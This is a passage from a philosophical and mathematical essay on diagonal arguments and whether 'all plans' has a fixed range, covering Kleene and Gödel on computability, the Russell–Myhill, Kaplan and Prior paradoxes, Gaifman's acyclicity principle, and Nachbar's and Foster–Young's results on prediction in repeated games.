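Like the diagonal program for left and right, g is computable and so is already on the list, say as fₖ. If g gave a result at k, we would have

g(k) = fₖ(k) + 1 = g(k) + 1,

and no number is equal to itself plus 1. So g gives no result at k. On that input it starts a copy of its own run, which starts another, and so on without end.

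This table shows how g can fit into a list, using four invented programs. A dash means that the program runs forever.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ | 4 | **–** | 4 | – |
| f₂ | 5 | 5 | **5** | 5 |
| f₃ = g | 1 | – | 6 | **–** |

Adding 1 to each diagonal entry gives 1, –, 6, –, which is the row for g. The diagonal construction normally works by changing every entry on the diagonal, but adding 1 to no result still gives no result. Kleene used a special equals sign for such cases, which holds when both sides have the same value or neither has any value, and in that sense g(k) equals g(k) + 1.

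Changing g to return 0 whenever fₙ(n) has no result makes it differ from every program on the list. But no program can carry out the changed rule, because it would have to determine which runs never end.

No other way of filling the gaps works either. Suppose some total program h agreed with g wherever g gives a result. Then h would be on the list, say as fₘ, and would give a result at m. By definition, g(m) would be h(m) + 1. Since h agrees with g at m, h(m) would equal h(m) + 1, which is impossible.

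### Why Kleene changed his mind

Kleene had run into this obstacle in 1933, as a doctoral student of Alonzo Church at Princeton. Church had devised a notation for functions called the λ-calculus, and proposed that the functions definable in it are all the functions that anyone could calculate by a fixed procedure. Kleene set out to refute this by diagonalizing, that is, by constructing a calculable function that the λ-calculus could not define. Wilhelm Ackermann had already gone beyond a class of calculable functions by another method, in a 1928 proof that a certain calculable function is not primitive recursive.

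Kleene soon saw that no fixed procedure could carry out the diagonal construction, and "became overnight a supporter of the thesis". The construction is guaranteed to give a result for every number only if it starts from a list of exactly those λ-definable functions that are defined for every number, and no procedure produces that list. A procedure can list all the λ-definable functions, including the partial ones, but the diagonal function of that list is already on it.

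The failure of one attempted refutation does not prove Church's proposal. Gödel regarded the proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory" at the time, according to a letter from Church that Kleene quotes. Better evidence came when logicians proved that definitions by Gödel and Turing, which look quite different, give the same functions.

By 1946 Gödel had changed his mind. In a lecture printed in *Kurt Gödel Collected Works Volume II* (1989), he called it "a kind of miracle" that, for computability, "the diagonal procedure does not lead outside the defined notion". This holds for total programs because their diagonal function is not computable, and for partial programs because theirs is computable but already on the list.

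Gödel contrasted computability with provability and definability, which we can define only relative to some formal system or language. When we reflect on any system of axioms, we find new axioms that are as evident as the old ones, and we can repeat this without end. This reasoning resembles Dummett's, but Gödel did not conclude that provability and definability have no fixed extent. For definability, he suggested a language with a name for every ordinal. If we then add the notion of truth for this language, we can define new properties of sets but no new sets.

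Gödel anticipated the objection that naming every ordinal is "too cheap a way out" because it makes uncountably many sets definable, whereas it is plausible that we can conceive of only countably many things. The same objection applies if we use his method to fix a totality of plans distinguished by content. We could count as a plan anything definable with names for ordinals, but most would be plans no agent could ever state.

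### The price of a complete list

Programs can be listed completely, but then we no longer know which of the listed programs ever act. An agent that picks a program from the list may reach a fork and never choose a branch.

If a program acts in a given situation, running it will eventually show this, but if it never acts, we may wait forever, as with the halting problem. Telling whether a program acts in every situation is harder still. Even a thousand successful runs can leave other situations untested, and a program that has run for a very long time without acting may still act.

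No program can list the programs that fail to be total, just as no program can list the total plans. Suppose a program could list the ones that fail. For any program e, we can write a plan that, in every situation, runs e on e's own number and then goes left. This plan fails to be total exactly when e never stops on its own number. We could then list the programs that never stop on their own number by watching for these plans to appear in the first list, but no program can do that.

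We could avoid this ignorance by setting a time limit. Suppose the agent runs each program for at most a million steps in each situation, and goes left if the program has not finished by then. Every program now determines an action in every situation, and we can list these time-limited plans and compute what each of them does. We can also write a program for the diagonal rule, which computes what time-limited plan n does in situation n and then does the opposite. This program also has a number, say k.

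In situation k the program must take more than a million steps, because if it finished in time, the agent would have to do the opposite of what it does. The agent therefore stops waiting and goes left. An agent with more time could follow the diagonal rule, but the rule is not one of the time-limited plans, so the list of those plans is still complete.

"All plans" could mean the total plans, the partial programs or the time-limited plans. Each choice gives the phrase a fixed range, and the diagonal construction gives us no reason to think the range changes during the argument.

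### Speaking of absolutely everything

This defence works for programs because they are finite texts, and finite texts form a set. But plans distinguished by content may be as numerous as the ordinals, which do not form a set. Someone who claims that these plans have a fixed range needs a general reason to think that "all" can cover everything of a kind, however many there are.

Absolutists think we can speak about absolutely everything, and relativists deny it. The things that "all" and "some" range over are called a domain. Rayo and Uzquiano (2006), in *Absolute Generality*, distinguish whether there is a domain that includes everything from whether we could ever use it. Absolutists answer yes to both, which seems natural at first. When we say that the empty set has no members, we mean that it has none at all, not just none within some limited range. Linnebo (2006), in *Sets, properties,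 and unrestricted quantification*, gives this example and the truth that everything is identical with itself, and observes that ordinary people understand such claims.

Relativists reply that a domain of everything would be a set of everything, which Russell's paradox rules out. They assume what Cartwright called the All-in-One Principle, that the objects in a domain must make up a set or something like a set. Cartwright did not accept this principle. Absolutists can state the alternative precisely in plural logic, which formalizes phrases such as "some things" and "one of them". They can say that there are some plans such that every plan is one of them, without mentioning a set of plans.

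Dummett's argument also needs a step from these plans to a plan that is not among them. An absolutist can reply that an extension procedure works on a list or a set, and that the plans as a whole may be neither.

For sets, the usual explanation is the iterative conception, on which sets form in stages and each set collects things from earlier stages. No stage comes after all the others, so there is no stage at which all sets are available to collect. Florio (2014), in *Unrestricted Quantification*, cites George Boolos as an example of an absolutist who denies that every condition determines a set. Boolos insisted that set theory is about "absolutely" all the collections there are.

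Alex Oliver (1998), in *Hazy totalities and indefinitely extensible concepts*, argues that "definite totality", the phrase on which Dummett's argument depends, is best understood as a disguised way of talking about many things at once. If so, it is hard to see how a totality could fail to be definite, since some things are simply those things. Oliver concludes that Dummett mistook haziness in our conception of some objects for haziness in the objects themselves. The example with four forks fits this diagnosis. Before we know whether the agent has a screen, it is unclear how many plans "all plans" covers, but neither the sixteen plans nor the 256 are hazy.

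Timothy Williamson and others have argued that relativists cannot state their own view. Florio sets out the problem for the claim that, for every domain, there is something not in it. If this claim covers every domain, it covers its own domain, and so implies that something in that domain is not in it. If the claim leaves some domains out, one of those might include everything. The sentence "Every totality of plans leaves out some plan" has the same problem. If "some plan" ranges over all plans, those plans are a totality that leaves none out. If it ranges over only some plans, the sentence doesn't cover the rest.

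This objection to relativism is weaker than it looks. Rayo and Uzquiano point out that a state of affairs can obtain even if nobody can describe it, and that relativists could still try to derive a contradiction from what absolutists say. Relativists may also be able to state their view after all, using schemas or talk of what is possible. In *Absolute Generality as a Higher-Order Identity*, Russo offers another formulation in higher-order logic and proves it consistent.

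Absolutists also face a limit on what they can state. Williamson showed that Russell's paradox returns for interpretations of a language if we treat interpretations as objects and let every condition determine one. Many absolutists respond by adopting an endless hierarchy of languages, in which interpretations belong to a higher level than objects. But Florio notes that they then cannot make a statement such as "every interpretation has a domain" about all levels at once.

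The best reply to the absolutist is to ask why some things form a set and others do not. Earth, Mars and Venus form a set, yet the sets that do not belong to themselves supposedly do not, even though they exist just as much as the planets do. According to Russo, this is why relativists want to keep the principle that any things can form a set, and accept that the range of "all" expands as a result. Studd (2017) sees a trade-off between generality and collectability at the centre of the dispute. The absolutist can answer with the iterative conception, on which sets are formed in stages, but relativists can then ask why the stages go exactly as far as they do. In Zermelo's 1930 picture, what is too large to be a set in one model of set theory is an ordinary set in the next.

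If plans are treated as programs, there is no trade-off, because the total plans and the partial programs already form sets. We can therefore accept the relativist's claim that any things can form a set and still deny that the range of "all total plans" ever expands. The same is true of plans distinguished by behaviour, if we accept uncountable sets.

Plans distinguished by content are more vulnerable, and avoiding talk of sets may not protect them. In *All Things Must Pass Away*, Spencer argues in purely plural terms that no things include everything. Suppose that every selection of things has its own object, different from the object for any other selection. By a version of Cantor's theorem, whenever there are two or more things, there are more ways to select some of them than there are things. If some things included everything, they would include an object for each selection, so there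 would be at least as many things as selections, which contradicts the theorem. An absolutist can avoid the contradiction by denying that every selection has its own object.

For many kinds of object, it is easy to deny that each selection of them has its own object of the same kind. This seems harder to deny for plans, because plans have contents. Given any plans, there might be a plan to go left exactly when someone mentions one of them, and a different selection of plans would give a plan with a different content. To keep a fixed totality of such plans, the absolutist has to say that some selections have no such plan.

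## The view that some plans about plans cannot be held

Anyone who thinks that "all plans" has a fixed range must accept that some sets of plans have no plan about them. This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because it holds even if there are only three plans. Suppose that A, B and C are the only plans, and that each is about one set of plans, as a plan to carry out everything on Monday's list is about the plans on that list. Three plans form eight sets: the empty set, {A}, {B}, {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. At least five of these sets therefore have no plan about them.

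In this example, plan A is about {A, B}, plan B is about {C}, and plan C is about {A}. The diagonal construction gives one of the five sets of plans that none of these three plans is about.

| | Includes A? | Includes B? | Includes C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A's set | **yes** | yes | no |
| Plan B's set | no | **no** | yes |
| Plan C's set | yes | no | **no** |

Reversing the answers on the diagonal gives no, yes, yes, which is the set {B, C}. We could add a fourth plan about {B, C}, but four plans form sixteen sets, and at least twelve of those would have no plan about them.

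Cantor's argument covers infinite collections too. Suppose that every set of plans has its own plan, which is about that set and no other. Then one of these plans is about w, the set of all plans that do not belong to the set they are about. That plan belongs to w if and only if it does not, so the supposition is false.

Klement mentions the possible objection that we define w by a pairing that is supposed to include w already. The objection has no force for three plans, where w is simply {B, C}.

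### The Russell–Myhill paradox

The supposition is tempting because it seems we can satisfy it by assigning to each set m of plans the plan to carry out every plan in m. In 1902 Russell discovered that the corresponding method for propositions, which assigns to each class m of propositions the proposition that every member of m is true, leads to a contradiction. Some of these propositions belong to the class they are about, such as "every proposition is true", which is itself a proposition. Others do not, such as the proposition that every member of the empty class is true. Let w be the class of those that do not, and let r be the proposition that every member of w is true.

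The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell-Myhill Paradox* derives the contradiction in two halves, which in words are as follows:

1. Suppose r is not in w. Then r is about a class that does not contain it, which is the condition for being in w. So r is in w.
2. Suppose r is in w. Then r is the proposition that every member of m is true, for some class m that does not contain r. But r is also the proposition that every member of w is true. If propositions about different classes are different propositions, m must be w, so r is not in w.

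Only the second half needs the assumption that propositions about different classes are different. Without that assumption, r could be about both w, which contains r, and some other class, which does not.

The logician John Myhill rediscovered the paradox in 1958, in a logic of meaning that Church had based loosely on the ideas of Gottlob Frege. Russell had told Frege about the paradox, and Frege blamed the notation. But Frege also believed that thoughts exist objectively, and there seems to be a different thought for every class of thoughts. Giving up classes does not avoid the paradox either, because Russell's version with properties remains.

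The argument carries over to plans. If I plan on Tuesday to carry out everything I planned on Monday, my plan is not among the plans it is about, but a plan to carry out everything I ever plan is. Let w be the set of all plans that are not among the plans they are about, and let r be the plan to carry out every plan in w. If plans about different sets are always different plans, r belongs to w if and only if it does not.

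In section 500 of *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), Russell considered giving up the corresponding assumption for propositions. Take a class m and add to it the proposition that every member of m is true. The proposition that every member of the enlarged class is true is equivalent to the one just added. If equivalent propositions were identical, a single proposition would be about both classes but might belong to only one of them, and the second half of the argument would fail.

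Russell rejected this solution because equivalent descriptions can differ. If we believe the epitaph that Charles II never said a foolish thing and never did a wise one, then "an even prime number other than 2" and "one of Charles II's wise deeds or foolish sayings" both apply to nothing, but nobody would call them the same description. Russell also considered dividing propositions into types, but he found this artificial and left the paradox unsolved.

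The escape works for plans distinguished by behaviour. Carrying out Monday's plans takes the same actions as carrying out Monday's plans together with the plan to do so. The escape is much less attractive for plans distinguished by content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if logically equivalent propositions were identical, anyone who believed a simple proposition would also believe every complicated equivalent of it. Someone who believed that it is raining, for example, would also believe that unless it is raining without wind, it is both raining and windy. Similarly, anyone with a simple plan would have every convoluted plan equivalent to it.

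If we keep the fine distinctions, we have to say that some sets of plans have no plan of their own. This is hard to accept if plans exist independently of anyone's thinking of them, since it is unclear why there could not be a plan to carry out every plan in w. It is easier if a plan exists only when some agent could have it.

### Kaplan's paradox

The philosopher David Kaplan raised a related problem about what someone could think. Possible-worlds semantics identifies a proposition with the set of possible worlds where it is true. Kaplan considered the principle that, for every proposition, there is a possible world where that proposition alone has a certain property Q. *The Hyperintensional Variant of Kaplan's Paradox* (Lenta 2024) gives the usual example, in which Q is the property of being thought by someone at a particular time, say noon. The principle then means that any proposition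 could be the only one anyone is thinking at noon.

If there were three possible worlds, there would be eight propositions, just as three plans form eight sets. In each world, at most one proposition is the only one anyone thinks at noon, so at least five of the eight could never be the only one. By Cantor's theorem, there are more propositions than worlds however many worlds there are, so some propositions are always ruled out in this way. The corresponding principle for plans is that, for any plan, an agent could have that plan and no other at noon.

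Kaplan blamed possible-worlds semantics, because he saw no good reason for logic to rule out such a property. David Lewis replied that the principle is false, since "all but an infinitesimal minority" of sets of worlds are too irregular to be the content of any thought. Lewis seems right about human thinkers, but Lenta objects that Q need not involve thought.

Distinguishing propositions more finely does not avoid the problem. Some philosophers add impossible worlds, so that two propositions can differ even if they are true in all the same possible worlds. Lenta shows that a weaker principle then leads to the same contradiction. For every proposition, it is either possible or impossible that only that proposition has Q, so there is a possible or impossible world where this is so. There must then be at least as many worlds as propositions, which again contradicts Cantor's theorem. This matters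 for plans distinguished by content, since two such plans can also differ even when their outcomes are the same.

A single proposition is enough to refute Kaplan's principle, so the number of worlds is inessential. Lindström observes in *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* that we can restate Kaplan's argument as a version of the liar paradox. Uzquiano (2018) notes in *Cantorian Counterexamples and the Limits of Thought* that one can prove the negation of the principle in a simple logic without considering sizes.

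### Prior's theorem and a plan at noon

Arthur Prior published the relevant theorem in 1961:

Q∀p(Qp → ¬p) → ∃p(Qp ∧ p) ∧ ∃p(Qp ∧ ¬p)

Q can stand for any phrase that turns a sentence into another sentence, such as "Kaplan says at midnight that". On that reading, the theorem is that if Kaplan remarks at midnight that all his midnight remarks are false, then at least one of them is true and at least one is false. We can also read Q as "the agent plans at noon that". A plan succeeds if what the agent plans comes about, and fails otherwise.

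Suppose, then, that an agent forms only one plan at noon, which is that every plan it forms at noon will fail.

1. If this plan succeeds, every plan the agent forms at noon fails, including this one. So it cannot succeed.
2. Since it fails, not every plan the agent forms at noon fails. At least one of them succeeds.
3. The plan that succeeds cannot be this one, so the agent formed another plan at noon, contrary to what we supposed.

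If the agent also plans at noon to have lunch at one o'clock, and does so, the lunch plan succeeds and the other fails, so there is no contradiction. But if these are its only plans and it misses lunch, the same contradiction arises. Whether an agent could have formed exactly these two plans at noon therefore depends on whether it has lunch an hour later.

Prior's own response to a similar case, in which someone writes on a whiteboard, was that the writer only seems to have written something. We might likewise say that our agent only seems to have a plan. The plan would then be harmless, like a program that waits for its own result and never returns one. Bacon, Hawthorne and Uzquiano (2016), in *Higher-Order Free Logic and the Prior-Kaplan Paradox*, reply that the theorem also applies when Q means "it seems that Kaplan writes that", so Prior would have to deny that the writer even seems to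 have written something. Others hold that the writer has written several things without our noticing, but they need to tell us what the extra ones are.

After exploring ways to avoid the theorem, Bacon and colleagues are inclined to accept it and reject Kaplan's principle. Logic alone would then rule out having certain thoughts without having others. Williamson, in *Reply to Bacon, Hawthorne, and Uzquiano*, accepts that such results follow in the logic he defends and that he cannot dismiss them as a problem only for others.

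Some limits of this kind are unremarkable. Nobody can kick the smallest policeman they will never kick. Bacon and colleagues also imagine someone who stands on a different square of a chessboard on each of sixteen days and touches some of the squares each day. On no day can this person touch exactly the squares that they do not touch on the day they stand on them. The argument is the same as with plans A, B and C, and the limit needs no further explanation, because nobody can touch a square on Tuesday that they do not touch on Tuesday.

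The noon plan is more puzzling because it seems so easy to form. The agent only has to think a short sentence and then think nothing else. Bacon and colleagues imagine someone who has never spoken and is about to utter the corresponding sentence and die. They find it absurd to suppose that logic would "clamp his larynx". They suggest instead that "thinks" may stand for several relations, which we fail to tell apart.

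Yu (2016), in *Fragmented Truth*, draws a different lesson from Russell–Myhill, Kaplan and Prior, and argues for a hierarchy of propositions that is always potential. On a similar view of plans, the noon plan would be about an earlier range of plans and would belong to a later one. But Prior's proof assumes that the noon plan is among the plans it is about, and concludes that no agent can have it alone. It does not show that any range leaves out a plan. Its conclusion is compatible with a fixed totality of plans, as long as we accept a limit on which plans an agent can have together. To say instead that the range grows, we have to reject the step from "every plan" to the noon plan.

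### Plans in levels

Russell's ramified theory blocks that step by sorting propositions into levels. Applied to plans, level 0 contains plans that do not mention plans, such as going left at the fork. Level 1 adds plans about level-0 plans, level 2 adds plans about level-1 plans, and so on. The noon plan must now specify a level, for example that every level-0 plan the agent forms at noon will fail. This is a level-1 plan, so it is not about itself. If it is the agent's only plan, there are no level-0 plans that could succeed, so it succeeds trivially. Levels also block the Russell–Myhill paradox, because a plan about every member of w is at a higher level than those members and so cannot be one of them.

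The drawback is that "every plan" no longer covers plans of every level. We normally infer from "everything is F" that any particular thing is F, but a statement about all level-0 plans implies nothing about a level-1 plan. Bacon and colleagues explain that any two universal quantifiers over propositions that both allow this inference without restriction are equivalent, so we cannot restore it and keep the levels. The inference from a particular case to "something is F" fails too. If the agent plans for its noon plans to fail, it does not follow that there is something at level 0 that the agent plans.

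Lenta reports an objection by C. Anthony Anderson that the theory may refute itself, because if we can't speak of all propositions at once, we can't say that all propositions have levels. Another worry is that the levels are merely a device for avoiding contradictions. Russell's vicious-circle principle would justify them, but someone who believes in a fixed totality of plans has little reason to accept the principle.

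Levels do not remove every surprising result either. Suppose an agent's only level-0 plan at noon is to have lunch, and its level-1 plan is that all its level-0 plans fail. The level-1 plan succeeds if the agent misses lunch and fails if it has lunch. So when an agent has only one level-0 plan, that plan and the level-1 plan can never both succeed or both fail. Bacon and colleagues give a general version of this result and point out that the possibility it excludes should look as reasonable to someone who accepts levels as to anyone else.

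They are more sympathetic to dividing thinking, but not propositions, into levels. An agent could then plan, in one sense of "plan", that everything it plans in another sense will fail. "All plans" would keep a single range, and only the relation between agents and plans would be divided into levels. Kaplan's principle would still be false, since there would be more propositions than worlds.

### Reasons that refer to one's own choice

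Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes a narrower restriction that applies only to an agent deciding what to do. In one of his puzzles, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $20 in total. A completely trustworthy man, who knows how Adam reasons, promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, but doing so to get the bonus would be rational, and so would not earn it. The same is true of taking both boxes to get the bonus. Whatever Adam chooses, he will immediately wish he had chosen otherwise.

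Gaifman's solution is that the promise cannot be one of Adam's reasons, so Adam should ignore it and take both boxes. The promise still means something to everyone else, because if Adam took one box on a whim, he would earn the bonus and probably be surprised to get it.

According to Gaifman's principle of acyclicity, an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the available options but not, in any essential way, to the agent's choosing among them. Signalling is an exception, as when I go to the airport so that a friend will know I chose to come. Agents may also refer freely to other people's choices and to their own past and future ones. Gaifman compares the principle to Russell's types, but it does not require dividing up what "all plans" covers.

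Under the principle, an agent could decide at noon to make all its morning plans fail, but it could not use the failure of the plans it is now choosing as a reason to choose them. This explains why a rational agent would not adopt the noon plan for that reason, but not why an agent could not form the plan on a whim. Prior's theorem also applies to an agent that forms it on a whim.

The principle also requires agents to ignore some information. Eve is deciding whether to lend a friend $1,000. She values repayment with interest at 13, repayment without interest at 7, losing the money at −16, and refusing the loan at 0. Her own probabilities for the first three outcomes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Cassandra, an expert with a good record, gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but also predicts that Eve will make the loan. If Eve gives Cassandra's probabilities a weight of 80%, lending has an expected value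 of −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would falsify Cassandra's prediction. If this lowers Cassandra's weight to 70%, the expected value of lending becomes 0.36, so Eve should lend. But lending would make the prediction true and restore Cassandra's credibility, so Eve should refuse again, and the cycle repeats without end.

Gaifman concludes that Eve may use the forecast about the loan, but not the one about her own decision, so she should refuse. More generally, agents may not use estimates of how likely they are to choose each option, as the philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn had already argued. An onlooker, unlike Eve, can use Cassandra's full record, including the forecast about Eve.

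This affects well-known problems about rational choice, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. There, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Identical twins might reason that they will choose alike and so should cooperate. Gaifman rejects this reasoning because it refers essentially to the player's own choosing. The reasoning also undermines itself, since a player who concludes that the other twin will cooperate does better by defecting.

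In Newcomb's problem, a player may take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. The closed box almost always contains $1,000,000 for people who take only that box, and nothing for people who take both. If the player judges that the choice has no bearing on what is already in the closed box, the principle forbids treating the choice as evidence about the contents, and the player should take both. But Gaifman doubts that someone who has seen enough rounds of the game can still judge that the choice has no bearing.

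## The view that good strategies leave any expected set

Gaifman's principle stops agents from reasoning about their own present choice, but they can still reason about other people's choices. In a game, that is enough to bring back the diagonal construction. In the simplest example, the plan "right, left, right, left" was missing from the first table, but nobody had a reason to follow it. In some games, a player would want to follow the missing plan because they would expect more from it than from any plan on the list.

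### Strategies, beliefs and best responses

In a repeated game, the same players choose actions simultaneously in every period and then see what the others chose. A history is the record of all choices so far. A strategy gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history, and it is pure if it never randomizes. Strategies are therefore plans whose situations are histories, and two strategies are the same if they give the same behaviour after every history. There are countably many histories but uncountably many strategies.

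A player's belief is a probability distribution over the opponent's strategies. A best response to a belief is a strategy with the highest expected payoff under that belief. Later payoffs count for less than earlier ones, but only slightly less if the player is patient. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's actual strategy.

The standard example is matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each show heads or tails. Even wins 1 from Odd if the coins match and loses 1 to Odd if they differ. Either player can secure an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin, and in the only equilibrium of the repeated game both do so in every period.

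Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players can reach equilibrium without starting there. They assumed that players know their own payoffs, maximize their expected payoff and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They also assumed, in effect, that each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent actually follows, though a slightly weaker condition is enough. The players' predictions then become accurate, and because the players respond optimally to those predictions, their play eventually approximates an equilibrium.

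For example, suppose that Odd always shows heads. Even gives this a probability of 1%, and gives the other 99% to Odd tossing a fair coin. Each head doubles the odds in favour of "always heads", so after fourteen heads Even is more than 99% sure of it. Even may still be wrong about what Odd would have done after histories that never occurred, but Kalai and Lehrer showed that some equilibrium leads to nearly the same play.

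If Even had given "always heads" a probability of zero, that probability would have stayed at zero. So it matters whether players have reason to choose strategies that their opponents consider possible.

### A best response that is a diagonal strategy

Let F be a method that forecasts Even's next action from any history. F assigns an action to every history, so it has the form of a strategy. Suppose that F is eventually right about every strategy in some set S, whoever it plays against, and that Odd relies on F and cares only about the current period. Odd's best response is then the following strategy d:

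after history h, d shows the side that F does *not* forecast after h.

The strategy d is not in S. If Even followed d, Even would always show the side that F does not forecast, so F would be wrong in every period, but F is eventually right about every strategy in S. Odd's best response to the forecasts is a diagonal strategy.

Using probabilities as forecasts doesn't avoid the problem. A footnote in Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996) describes a strategy that takes an action with certainty whenever the forecast gives it a probability of at most 1/2, and otherwise takes the other action. The forecast probability is then off by at least 1/2 in every period, so no forecasting method works against all strategies. The strategy can calculate the forecasts from the history, so nobody has to announce them (announced predictions raise a further problem). If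 the forecasting method is a program, so is this strategy, and therefore no program can forecast every strategy that a program can carry out.

Even, by contrast, wants to match the forecast of Odd's action, so Even's best response is to copy F, which may well belong to S. If S contains only "always heads", for example, F can forecast heads every time, and copying it means always showing heads. But suppose that for every strategy in S, the same strategy with heads and tails swapped is also in S. Then if F were in S, d would be too, which is impossible. Under this modest condition, neither player's best response is in S.

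### Nachbar's theorem

Players usually start with a belief about the opponent's strategy, and any such belief yields a forecasting method. In Nachbar's example, each player thinks the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin every time, and gives each possibility some probability. If the opponent does follow one of these strategies, the player will learn to predict the opponent's play.

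None of the three is a best response, because none makes use of what the player learns. One best response for Even is to show either side in period 1 and then always show whichever side Odd showed first. Similarly, Odd can always show the opposite of Even's first choice. If both start with heads, the game goes like this:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
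| Even shows | H | H | H | H |
| Odd shows | H | T | T | T |

After seeing both heads and tails, Even becomes certain that Odd is tossing a coin. Every action is equally good against a coin, so Even keeps showing heads and loses every period. Even had assigned zero probability to the strategy that Odd had reason to choose.

Adding strategies to the three would not solve the problem as long as the set stays diverse. Nachbar's theorem, published in 1997, concerns the strategies that players regard as conventional. It assumes that the set of conventional strategies is neutral, which means roughly that it does not depend on the payoffs, treats players and actions alike, and includes trivial variants of its members and some pure strategies. The theorem covers games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. If the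 players are impatient enough, no beliefs let them predict all conventional play and also have conventional best responses. In many of these games, including matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors, this is true however patient they are.

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2003) generalized the theorem using three conditions on the sets of strategies that players expect of each other.

1. **Learnability.** If both players follow strategies from these sets, each comes to forecast the other's next action accurately, except perhaps in a vanishing share of periods.
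2. **Consistency.** Each player has a strategy in the set expected of them that is as close as we like to a best response to their own belief.
3. **Diversity.** Take any pure strategy in one player's set and any rule that converts that player's actions into the opponent's. The opponent's set contains a strategy that applies the rule to the first player's action in almost every period of the resulting play. Also, for every randomizing strategy in a set, the set contains a pure strategy whose actions the randomizing one always takes with at least some fixed probability.

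No beliefs satisfy all three conditions in a game where each player can secure more by randomizing than by any single action. In matching pennies, for instance, a player can secure an expected payoff of 0 by flipping a coin, but only −1 by choosing a single action. The result also holds in games without weakly dominant actions if the players are sufficiently impatient. The earlier theorem left largely open whether players could avoid this result by randomizing and settling for nearly optimal strategies. The new theorem shows that they cannot. As Nachbar (2005) puts it in the published version, if the sets are rich enough and learnable, neither player "anticipates any of his opponent's best responses".

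The proof relies on what Nachbar calls an evil twin. For matching pennies it goes as follows.

1. Take any pure strategy s that Odd thinks Even might follow. Its evil twin is a strategy for Odd that, after every history, works out what s will show and shows the other side.
2. By diversity, the twin is among the strategies that Even thinks Odd might follow.
3. By learnability, if Even followed s and Odd followed the twin, Even would come to predict Odd's actions.
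4. Even would then expect to lose 1 in each period for a long time to come, and could expect 0 by tossing a coin. Hopes for the distant future cannot make up the difference, because discounting makes them count for too little.
5. So s is not a best response to Even's belief after that history. Since Even thought the history possible, s was not a best response to begin with.

This covers every pure strategy in the set. A randomizing strategy can be a best response only if every pure strategy it might follow is one too, and we have just seen that the ones in the set are not. Nachbar needs a further estimate for strategies that are only nearly optimal. The argument holds as long as Even is prepared to predict the twin, whether or not Odd ever uses it.

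Sets defined by a limit on complexity are diverse in this sense. Examples are the set of strategies that remember only the last ten periods and the set of strategies that a program can carry out. A best response to a belief that covers such a set must exceed the limit, and raising the limit only makes the best response more complex.

A belief that gives positive probability to every computable strategy is not computable, for the same reason that no program can list all total plans. A player with such a belief may therefore have no computable best response. If the belief is computable, the player can compute a nearly best response, but the belief gives zero probability to some computable strategies.

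### Where the theorem does not apply

Nachbar's theorem covers many games, but not all. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is weakly dominant, so an impatient player can always defect, whatever they believe, and the opponent can easily expect this. Nachbar also leaves open the case of patient players in games that have no weakly dominant action and in which randomizing guarantees no higher a payoff than a single action does.

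The theorem also does not apply to sets that are not diverse. The strategies of a single equilibrium are learnable and consistent, but players who expect only those strategies have already coordinated their beliefs, and learning was supposed to explain that coordination. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs one of the more interesting exceptions, a class that contains all computable strategies and its own best responses.

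The diversity condition is also open to question because it doesn't take payoffs into account, and Nachbar accepts that a prudent player who did so might not satisfy it. The theorem shows that keeping an open mind about a broad range of strategies isn't enough to guarantee that players will predict successfully. It doesn't show that prediction will fail, or even that it is likely to.

### Players who almost never learn to predict

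Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), obtained a stronger conclusion by making the payoffs uncertain. In their example, two people play matching pennies for snacks and drinks instead of money, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Formally, we add a small random amount to each payoff once, before the game begins. Each player knows how the amounts were drawn but sees only their own payoffs. They then play the same game forever, seeing each other's actions.

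According to the theorem, if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also fails to come close to an equilibrium. A player counts as learning to predict if the average squared error of their forecasts tends to zero, so they can still make occasional bad forecasts. The theorem holds whatever the players initially believe, however they learn from each other's actions, and however patient they are, as long as they discount the future at all.

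The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current period. If Even is sure to show heads and Odd predicts it, Odd shows tails. But if Even predicts that, Even shows tails instead. Both forecasts can therefore be accurate only if someone randomizes, and a perfectly rational player randomizes only when both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose that Odd thinks Even will show heads with probability 0.127. Odd is indifferent only if

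0.127a + 0.873b = 0.127c + 0.873d,

where a and b are Odd's payoffs from showing heads when Even shows heads or tails, and c and d are the corresponding payoffs from showing tails. Only finitely many histories can precede a given period, so only finitely many forecasts are possible. The chance that randomly drawn payoffs satisfy one of the corresponding equations exactly is zero.

Patient players might instead avoid randomizing by using elaborate conditional strategies that are predictable. Foster and Young rule this out by proving that if both players learned to predict, there would be arbitrarily long stretches in which both randomized in every period. Players randomize only when they are indifferent, and the payoffs that would keep a player indifferent throughout a long enough stretch have probability zero.

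This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's result. If both players' beliefs contained a grain of truth, both players would learn to predict, so for almost all payoffs at least one belief must lack that grain. The players may consider every strategy, but they can't give each one positive probability, because there are uncountably many.

The result depends on perfect rationality, because a player who tolerates tiny losses can randomize without being exactly indifferent. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, cites work by Noguchi in which suitable beliefs lead nearly optimal players close to equilibrium even when payoffs are perturbed in this way. An onlooker may also see more order than the players do. In matching pennies, if both players respond only to how often the other has shown heads, the long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium, even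 though neither player learns to predict the next move.

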